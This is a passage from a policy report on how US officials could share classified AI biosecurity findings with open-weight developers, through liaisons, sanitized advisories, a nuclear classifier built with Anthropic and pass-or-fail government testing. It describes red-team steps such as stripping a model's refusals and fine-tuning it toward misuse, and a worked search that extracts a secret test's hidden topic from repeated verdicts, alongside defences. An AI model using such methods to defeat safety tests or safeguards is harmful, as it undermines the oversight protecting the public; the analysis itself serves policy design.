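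Hersman acknowledges that few people could take part. The centre would rely on a small core of cleared experts and give others one-time read-ins. She considers it neither realistic nor appropriate to spread sensitive information widely inside AI companies, especially where foreign nationals work. The engineers would depend on products at lower levels of classification. She does not discuss what happens when no such product exists and someone still has to tell the engineers to stop a release.

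Hersman also identifies a legal problem for liaisons. Export control and nonproliferation laws forbid sharing information that could help spread weapons, and a company that passes on controlled findings may face civil or criminal penalties, so saying nothing is safer. She thinks a centre with a clear mandate could settle who may receive such information, although Congress might have to change the law. For an open project whose contributors live abroad, even an unclassified explanation could raise the question of whether sharing it is legal.

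Hersman writes almost entirely about "frontier" companies but does not define the word. If it means the few companies with the most advanced models, it leaves out most open-weight developers, including some that are only months behind. She asks the founders to plan for adding new companies, so the limit might be temporary. Open-weight developers would have trouble meeting her rule that benefits should flow in both directions, because they cannot report how people use downloaded weights. They could contribute their own test results and early copies of their models instead.

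Rosen and Covino would build on an existing agency rather than create a centre. They want the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, to work with CAISI to collect information about AI risks and share it at suitable levels of classification. The recipients would include "industry" in general, so an open-weight company could qualify, whereas their recommendations on testing and security are for frontier developers. They would also raise CAISI's funding to at least $84 million a year, more than five times its present level.

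The idea of seating company experts beside intelligence analysts predates the current worry about AI. In 2019 NIAC, a council of executives that advises the president on infrastructure, recommended a command centre where government analysts and company cyber experts with clearances would work side by side. Hersman was still arguing for a comparable body for AI more than six years later.

### What happened when the government shared secrets about hacking

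In 2011 the Pentagon began a pilot in which internet carriers used classified NSA data to screen defence contractors' email. *Sharing Intelligence Helps Contractors Strengthen Cyber Defenses* (Department of Defense, 2011) reports that, halfway through the first 90 days, Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn said the pilot had stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions. He said it had also revealed hundreds of signatures (patterns that identify malicious code) that participants would not otherwise have seen.

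Carnegie Mellon University then evaluated the pilot for the Pentagon and was less impressed. The pilot detected 52 cases of malicious activity, but only two of those detections came from NSA data that the companies did not already have, ExecutiveGov reported, citing the Washington Post. Some of the early signatures were "stale when deployed", according to the Benton Institute's *Cyber defense effort is mixed, study finds*. Lynn may have counted everything the pilot caught, while the evaluators also considered what the companies could have blocked without it.

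Two cases in 52 is about 4 percent, which suggests that classified findings contain few surprises. Biology may be different, because defence contractors see attacks on their own networks every day, while AI developers have little direct evidence about people who want biological weapons. The evaluators also found that the data could particularly help companies with weaker defences. If that holds for AI, the small developers that nobody briefs would gain more from a briefing than the large laboratories.

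The pilot grew into a programme called Enhanced Cybersecurity Services. DHS gave classified signs of hacking to service providers with clearances, which used them to protect customers without disclosing the signs to them. In February 2013, President Obama ordered the programme's expansion to all 16 critical infrastructure sectors. The DHS Office of Inspector General's audit *Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program* (2014) found that the programme had reached only three sectors by March 2014, with two providers in operation.

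Sixty organisations had asked about taking part and 22 had signed agreements, but most of the 22 lacked the security capabilities they needed. Vetting could take eight months. The auditors also faulted DHS for limited outreach. DHS analysts reviewed each indicator by hand and could not check whether it was accurate. One provider told the auditors that most of what it received was unclassified and available elsewhere.

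The Council on Foreign Relations' *Sharing Classified Cyber Threat Information With the Private Sector* (2018) attributes slow adoption partly to the programme's "black box" nature. Customers complained that they could not find out what their provider had blocked or why. This complaint matters even more for a liaison. A wrongly blocked email does a company little harm, so if companies hesitated to accept unexplained decisions about email, they will probably be much more reluctant to accept one about a model that took a year to build.

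A similar service for AI could filter a developer's training data with a secret list and return the rest. The developer would not need a liaison, but it could compare the data before and after and see what had been removed. To prevent this, the service would have to train the model as well or withhold the original data from the developer, and few companies would agree to either.

The Council also found that many infrastructure companies have foreign owners, which counts against them under the clearance rules, and that many chief executives refuse background checks. It recommended letting a company take part without clearing its chief executive or directors. That would widen access but leave more liaisons advising executives who cannot be told the reason for the advice.

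Keeping track of who holds clearances seems easier. In a later audit, the DHS Office of Inspector General (2017) found that DHS had properly accounted for the clearances of private-sector recipients of cyber threat data. A record of recipients helps investigators find the source of a leak, though it cannot prevent one.

A more recent programme shows how briefings might reach small companies cheaply. Under the Critical Infrastructure Intelligence Initiative, infrastructure operators with Secret clearances could watch monthly briefings over secure video at state and local fusion centres, where police and other agencies share intelligence. According to ODNI's *Critical Infrastructure Intelligence Initiative (CI3)*, the briefings added classified context to public alerts about hacking. A start-up could use such a centre without building its own secure room. However, a monthly briefing could easily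 come too late for a model's release, and a Secret clearance would not be enough for a biological finding classified Top Secret.

Rosen and Covino want new AI channels to copy this initiative, but its future is doubtful. In August 2025 ODNI called the cyber centre that ran it redundant and said it would move the core functions elsewhere. It said the same of its National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center, the office whose work was closest to biological risk. An opinion article, The Cipher Brief's *Cutting Cyber Intelligence Undermines National Security*, predicted that the briefings would shrink or end. It is unclear whether they continue. A standing AI centre would need a basis in law to be safer from the same treatment, which Congress never gave the cyber centre.

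These programmes stayed small. MITRE (2024) concluded that efforts in particular sectors had made some progress but had not reached a scale that matched the threat to critical infrastructure. As far as the audits and later reviews show, none of the programmes failed because a company leaked secrets.

### Four developers

An American start-up such as Reflection AI could use any of the three forms. Its own liaison would suit it best if she were also a founder, because the person who knew the classified reason for stopping a release would then make the decision. A junior scientist in that role might have to stop a release that investors had been promised, without being able to defend the decision. A shared liaison would cost less and could start sooner if a national laboratory already employed her. A standing centre might not admit the start-up unless the centre's founders counted it as a frontier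 company.

A university laboratory would find it easier to recruit a liaison than to use one. Many American professors are citizens, and some already hold clearances for other work. But a cleared professor who told a doctoral student to drop a chapter, or removed a model from a paper that reviewers had already read, could not explain why. Some universities do not accept classified research, partly to avoid such situations. A scientist at a national laboratory could advise several university groups so that the professors would not have to keep the secret themselves, but students and co-authors would still notice that something had changed. The advice would work best before a project began, when the professor could choose different training data.

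A French company such as Mistral could not get an American clearance for a French liaison in Paris, but it could choose an American employee of a US subsidiary. She could not tell executives abroad the reasons for her advice, and the US government would have to approve even the wording she used with a foreign audience. If Washington shared a finding with the French government instead, a liaison with a French clearance could receive it. Hersman prefers a network of national bodies to one joint centre and suggests adding the Five Eyes intelligence partners later, but France is not a Five Eyes member. Under NSPM-11, the State Department is to plan how to share with allies what American intelligence learns about threatening foreign AI. That might cover a finding about a Chinese model that French companies build on, but probably not one about an American model.

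No form of liaison works for a Chinese company. The United States would not clear a Moonshot employee, a shared liaison could not tell the employee anything that officials wanted to keep from Beijing, and a centre built to protect American AI from China would not admit the company. A Chinese company would also be the least likely to believe unexplained advice. If an American official told Moonshot not to publish a model that competes with American ones, its managers would have good reason to suspect a commercial motive, and the official could not show them the evidence that might change their minds.

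## Sanitized advisories and pass-or-fail testing

A sanitized advisory is an unclassified notice drawn from classified findings, with sources and hazardous detail removed. Its readers need no clearance, so it can reach developers that a cleared liaison could not serve, including foreign companies and volunteer projects, and they can show it to the engineers who build the model. But a notice sent to dozens of developers will probably become public, so it must be of little use to an attacker while still being specific enough for developers to act on. If no wording meets both conditions, officials could test a developer's model in secret and say only whether it passed.

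### How a classified report becomes an unclassified one

US intelligence agencies already write shareable versions of secret reports, called tearlines. In paper reports, the shareable text appeared below a line where the recipient could tear the page. ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive, defines a tearline as the part of a report that gives its substance without identifying sensitive sources, methods or other operational information. A tearline has fewer restrictions than the full report and, when possible, a lower classification. The Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Directive Promotes Use of “Tearline” Documents* connects the directive to a 2004 intelligence reform law.

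Suppose a classified report describes a test in which scientists at a national laboratory removed a particular model's refusals, and the model then helped 9 of 12 novices complete one step of laboratory work. The report also includes an informant's claim that a terrorist group has been stuck at that step for a year. To write a tearline, an official would remove the references to the informant and the group, then make the rest less specific, changing the model's name to "some recent open-weight models" and the step to "a stage of weapons-related laboratory work". The agency that wrote the report would have to approve the wording.

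The directive mostly protects sources. An agency may leave out details that identify an informant, covert action, or information that a foreign government supplied on condition of secrecy. The directive has no general category for technical details that would help an attacker, although the head of an agency can exempt specific information if the director of national intelligence agrees. In ordinary intelligence work, officials can usually protect the source and still pass on the substance, but the substance of a biological finding may be its most dangerous part, so officials would have to obscure what the developer needs to know.

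The directive's deadlines would suit AI releases fairly well. Under it, an agency should generally answer a routine request for a tearline within seven days and an urgent one within 24 hours. If the finding already existed, a routine request could have produced a notice during the eleven days of Kimi K3's staged release.

Tearlines must also be faithful to the original report. For raw reports of some threats inside the United States, the agency must state how credible the source is and tell recipients if that assessment changes. An advisory about AI could similarly state how confident officials are and whether anyone has repeated the test. A correction would matter a great deal to a developer that was holding back a model because of a mistaken finding.

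The directive probably does not cover AI test results. It binds intelligence agencies, and CAISI is not one. A laboratory's test of a model also may not count as an intelligence report. A report's recipient can request a tearline, propose wording and appeal a refusal, but an open-weight developer that never saw the report would not know to ask. CAISI could ask on its behalf. As a civilian agency, CAISI has been able to share findings with the public and other researchers, but the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that analysts thought this unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control.

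### A ladder of detail

Officials can choose how much to disclose. The table sets out five levels, with invented wording for each.

| Advisory | What a developer could do | What an attacker could learn |
|---|---|---|
| "Models of this class need a pre-release check." | Run worst-case fine-tuning, ask for a government test, or release in stages | Little beyond what officials have already said in public |
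| "We are concerned about any model that scores above 60 percent on this public test after fine-tuning." | Compare its own score, and delay or withhold the weights if the score is too high | Which published models are above the line |
| "The concern is in virology." | Hire virologists to test the model, or filter the whole field | A field where many attackers would look anyway |
| "The concern is this particular subject." | Filter and test for exactly that subject | The subject |
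| "Filtering out everything on this published list brought a test model below our level of concern." | Apply the same filter before its next training run | That the danger is somewhere on the list |

The last advisory is the most useful to a developer that has not started training, yet it reveals less than the one above it. A developer does not need to know which subject is dangerous if it has an effective measure and is willing to lose some harmless knowledge along with the hazardous part. The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* did little harm to general ability, so the loss might be tolerable for a general-purpose model, though it would be much harder to accept for one meant for biologists.

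Before officials could recommend the measure, somebody would have to test it by training models with and without the filter and running the classified test on both. CAISI's budget is small, so it could do little of this testing on large models, and results from small models might not hold for larger ones.

The broadest advisory depends on how officials define the class it covers, which would have to include biological models like Evo 2. If the class is so broad that every developer gets the same notice several times a year, developers will stop paying attention to it.

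To name an area, officials could borrow categories that biologists have already published. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) describes a refusal benchmark, BioTIER, that sorts its 542 prompts into three tiers. One covers a narrow set of topics that SecureBio thinks developers should restrict, another covers riskier research that verified scientists should be able to discuss, and the last covers biology that should be open to everyone. An advisory could name the tier without naming the topic. This would reveal little if the danger lay in the most restricted tier, where developers already expect it. If the danger lay in the open tier, the advisory would be far more useful to developers, but attackers would also learn from it that a subject everyone considers harmless is dangerous.

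Advisories can also reveal more together than separately. Suppose the danger could lie in any of 64 topics, and one notice narrows it to 16. A later notice, about a different feature of the same finding, also fits 16 of the 64. If the two features are unrelated, only about four topics will fit both notices. To address this problem, the classification order allows officials to classify a collection of facts that are individually unclassified. A single office would therefore have to track everything officials have already disclosed about each finding.

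### Warnings about software flaws

Government warnings about hacking show how such notices work when a fix exists. The NSA found a serious flaw in how Windows checked digital certificates, which computers use to confirm that a website or program is genuine, and told Microsoft privately. On January 14, 2020, Microsoft released a fix, and the NSA published an advisory urging everyone to install it. The advisory described what an attacker could do with the flaw but gave no instructions for exploiting it. Within two days, outside researchers had figured out how to do so and published working demonstrations.

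The early warning still protected anyone who installed the fix promptly, but many people are slow to install fixes. In March 2017 Microsoft repaired a flaw that the NSA had been using for hacking, reportedly after the agency warned it that the hacking tool had been stolen. The tool appeared online in April, and in May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, malicious software that infected roughly 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Many of those computers still lacked the March fix.

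An advisory about biology would offer no such repair for copies already in circulation. The Windows case also suggests that officials should not rely on vague wording for long, because experts who know roughly where a problem is may find it within days.

### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 biologists tried something close to a sanitized advisory. Two research teams, one in Wisconsin and one in the Netherlands, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might spread among people. Both teams had US government funding and had submitted papers to leading journals.

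The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that attackers could misuse, recommended publishing the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The health department agreed and passed the advice to the authors and journals, who were free to ignore it. According to a timeline from the National Academies, the government was also working on a way to give flu researchers secure access to the missing details.

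That system still didn't exist when the board met again a few months later. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) describes a "critical need" for one and warns of complex questions, many of them legal. Federal policy had no ready-made category between public and classified. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* explains that basic research was supposed to be open and that classification was the accepted way to restrict the rare exceptions. The American team had submitted its paper to a British journal and the Dutch team had chosen an American one, so no single country controlled both the research and its publication.

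The board reversed itself at that second meeting, in March 2012. By then the researchers had presented more data to the World Health Organization and revised their papers, and the board was due to hear a classified briefing. It voted unanimously to publish the American paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the Dutch one after some clarifications. The majority concluded that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and could help countries watch for dangerous strains. It also worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding public health information they needed. The six dissenters thought the Dutch paper would be directly useful to an attacker and that monitoring systems at the time could not use it quickly. On April 20 the director of the National Institutes of Health announced that he and the health secretary agreed with the majority, as Akst reported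 in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov’t*.

Officials who want to warn AI developers would start from a better position than those who handled the H5N1 papers. They own a classified finding, so they don't have to persuade anyone to withhold it, and only dozens of developers need it, whereas flu surveillance involves laboratories all over the world. But the H5N1 plan failed partly because officials announced the redaction before they had a way to deliver the full version. An AI advisory would fail in the same way if officials told developers to ask for more detail before settling who could receive it. Expert judgement can also change quickly, as the reversal showed. A developer that abandoned a model because of an early warning might find four or five months later that most of the experts no longer considered it dangerous.

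### A nuclear secret turned into a tool

Officials can also share a tool built with secret knowledge, so that the developer benefits from the knowledge without seeing all of it. In April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear weapons, began testing whether Anthropic's models would share sensitive information about such weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

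After a year of tests, the NNSA wrote a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic could receive, and Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. Anthropic could not share its users' conversations and the NNSA could not share everything it knew, so they tested the classifier on artificial conversations. Anthropic generated test prompts from the NNSA's examples and ran the classifier on them, and the NNSA checked whether the labels were right. They repeated this several times to make the classifier more precise.

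The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the worrying prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were worrying. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* reports a total of more than 300 prompts, so perhaps 80 were harmless. Even with no false alarms on 80 prompts, the underlying false alarm rate could be as high as about 4 percent.

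That matters because hardly any real conversations are about building a nuclear weapon. If 1 in 10,000 were, and the classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every real case. When Anthropic ran the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, it flagged harmless discussions of news from the Middle East. A further step cleared them by reviewing several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. No known public report gives its error rates on real conversations or describes its later performance.

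A similar tool for biology would help the companies that host an open-weight model, including its developer, but would do nothing about downloaded copies.

However, before release, the developer could run the classifier over its training documents and discard those it flags, or use it to grade the model's answers during worst-case fine-tuning. A classifier trained on conversations would need to be adapted to scientific papers and to work well on a subject where harmless and dangerous texts share much of their vocabulary. If it met both conditions, the developer could filter out a secret subject without anyone at the company being told what it was.

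Someone with a copy of the tool could still run millions of texts through it and gradually learn what worries the government from which ones it flags. Anthropic can keep its classifier on its own servers. A small developer would be safer sending its texts to a government service than holding a copy. The service could limit the number of requests but, like any secret filter, could not hide what it removed.

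Anthropic offered its approach to other companies as a blueprint for building similar safeguards in partnership with the NNSA. There is no public evidence that the NNSA has given its indicators to an independent open-weight developer. A start-up would first need a working relationship with the agency, and Anthropic had worked with the NNSA for a year before receiving the list of indicators.

### Sharing findings between companies

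Companies can also warn one another without any government secret being involved. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary agreement that all of its members signed in March 2025. It covers three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks
- threats, meaning attempts to break into frontier models or manipulate them
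- capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help with biological weapons

The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), they may use what they receive only for safety and security, which includes designing tests, improving safeguards and training models to close known gaps. A member could probably use a warning about a biological subject to change an open-weight model before publishing it. No member could pass on a classified finding, because the agreement does not override the classification rules.

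The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that by February 2026 the members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and used the agreement to develop guidance on prompts with both harmless and harmful biological uses. The Forum also says the exchange has led to concrete improvements but gives no examples that outsiders could check.

Joining the Forum depends less on capability than the word "frontier" suggests. The Forum's *Our mission* counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. An open-weight developer only months behind the leaders could well meet that standard. The Arc Institute would not meet it through Evo 2, which is not a general-purpose model. The other conditions may be harder to meet. Criteria that the Forum published in 2024, in *Membership*, require a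 firm to disclose how it evaluates and reduces risks, show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, support outside research, and help fund the Forum for at least three years.

The Forum plans to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. It also wants to distribute tools that are too sensitive to publish. If the trial included Reflection AI or Mistral, they could get much of what members learn without joining. A university group would probably have to wait longer.

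### Coordinated disclosure

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed a system with a wider reach. They adapted it from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a repair before going public. In their version, anyone who finds a dangerous AI capability reports it to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator passes important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can act on them.

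The proposal includes a hypothetical case in which improvements to an open-source biological design tool make it meaningfully better at designing pathogens. Reports through the coordinator would let governments follow the tool's progress and gradually prepare countermeasures. This is a realistic aim for a tool that is already public, because it doesn't require withdrawing the tool.

An open-weight developer could take part as both a finder and a defender. To protect it from a classified finding, though, the system would have to work in the opposite direction from usual, with the government as the finder and the developer as the party that needs time to respond. The coordinator would still have to write a sanitized version of the finding. In computer security, the response period starts when someone finds the flaw, but for an open-weight model the more important deadline is the day the developer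 publishes the weights.

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues also identified gaps that would have weakened the system from the start, including disagreement over which capabilities are dangerous and a lack of agencies clearly responsible for particular risks. They proposed strengthening the reporting duties in President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Unless Congress acted, a coordinator would now have to rely mostly on voluntary reports.

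### Testing as a service

With pass-or-fail testing, nobody has to write a description of the danger. It could work as follows:

1. The developer sends its finished weights to a government tester before publishing them.
2. In a secure building, the tester removes the model's refusals, trains the model towards misuse as an attacker might, and puts the secret questions to it.
3. The tester compares the results with a secret threshold.
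4. The developer receives one word, "pass" or "fail".

Officials would have to decide beforehand that the verdict is unclassified. The developer could then share it with all its engineers, including foreign ones. Giving the tester the weights would also be a smaller concession for the developer than for a closed laboratory, since the developer plans to publish them anyway. It would still want the tester to keep them secure until then.

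The federally funded research centres that could host a shared liaison could also run the tests. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists argues that such centres have no stake in the outcome because they don't depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would make the final decision. A biological version would also need biologists and probably a laboratory.

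The June order on cyber testing shows what can go wrong when developers are not guaranteed a verdict. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepts that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out what the government can detect. But she warns that a model's own developers may not learn the result if they lack clearances, and that smaller companies cannot find out what the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently. A promise to give every developer a verdict would solve only the first problem.

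A "fail" gives the developer good reason to delay or withhold the weights, but it does not show what to fix. The developer could try a broad filter or another round of training and resubmit the model, and the new result would show whether the change had worked.

A "pass" needs careful wording because it would mean only that the tester found no serious danger with the methods available at the time. Attackers may find better methods a year later, when the developer can no longer withdraw the model. Results near the threshold may also vary, since SecureBio found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. The tester should run the questions several times and fail any model that passes only narrowly.

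### How verdicts leak

One verdict reveals very little, but a series of them can reveal exactly what the government is hiding. Suppose the hidden danger lies in one of 64 topics, and a model fails only if it knows that topic. Someone who wants to find the topic can submit versions of the model with different topics left out of the training data. Each verdict rules out half of the remaining possibilities, so six are enough, because 2⁶ = 64. Here the dangerous topic is number 23:

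| Test | Topics left out | Verdict | Where the danger could still be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–32 | Pass | 1–32 |
| 2 | 1–16 | Fail | 17–32 |
| 3 | 17–24 | Pass | 17–24 |
| 4 | 17–20 | Fail | 21–24 |
| 5 | 21–22 | Fail | 23–24 |
| 6 | 23 | Pass | 23 |

A longer list of topics offers little protection. With 1,000 topics, ten verdicts would be enough.

The searcher could also choose all the versions in advance. Six companies could each submit one at the same time, with the topics divided up so that every topic produces a different pattern of six verdicts. None of the companies would appear to be testing the system.

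The expense would stop most people, because leaving topics out means training each version from scratch, and a small, cheap model might know too little to fail the test. A searcher could save money by teaching selected topics to a model that already passes. A foreign government could afford either approach, and it might be more interested in what American scientists know about weapons than in the model.

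Honest developers would also learn something. If a company fails, filters out 16 of the 64 topics because its biologists suspect them, and then passes, it knows that the danger is among those 16. Two well-chosen verdicts would give it as much information.

### Protecting the secret

The simplest defence is to limit resubmissions. Someone with two verdicts can narrow 64 topics to 16 at best, and a third verdict can narrow them to eight. The limit should apply to families of similar models rather than companies, because partners could pool their verdicts or set up new firms. But a developer whose model fails needs at least one more test to learn whether its repair worked, so a limit of one test per model would remove much of the benefit of testing.

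Officials could require a standard repair before any second test. A developer that fails would have to filter out all 64 topics, or apply another broad measure from a published list, and then resubmit. The developer would learn from a pass only that the danger was somewhere on the list. It would lose more harmless biology than necessary and might have to repeat an expensive training run, so it would do better to apply the filter before first submitting its model.

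Broad verdicts also help, because an ordinary developer would not know whether biology, chemistry or hacking had caused a "fail". But a determined searcher could get around this by changing only the biology between versions. Testing for several dangerous topics at once doesn't help much either. If five of the 64 topics were dangerous, finding all of them would take at least 23 verdicts, but the searcher could still identify one with six verdicts by starting with a version that lacks every topic and restoring them in order.

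Adding random errors to test results is a poor defence against such searches. Officials should never pass a dangerous model on purpose, but they could fail some harmless ones. If they failed 10 percent of harmless versions, a typical search with three versions that should pass would still receive no false results 73 percent of the time (0.9³). One in ten honest developers with a harmless model would also have to delay it needlessly.

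Human judgement may work better than any of these rules. The testers have the weights and can see that a company has submitted four nearly identical models, each missing a different part of biology. An honest developer has little reason to do that, so the testers could refuse the next version or ask for an explanation before testing it. Six companies with one model each would be harder to spot, but the testers could compare submissions across companies before giving verdicts.

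Chinese developers could use a pass-or-fail testing service more easily than any other remedy, since Moonshot or Z.ai would only have to send weights that they were about to publish. Officials would have to assume that Beijing might direct the submissions. They could limit each Chinese company to one verdict per release, on the version it publishes. Even over several releases, these verdicts would reveal little unless the developer deliberately varied the topics. Moonshot might still ignore a "fail" that it had no way to check.
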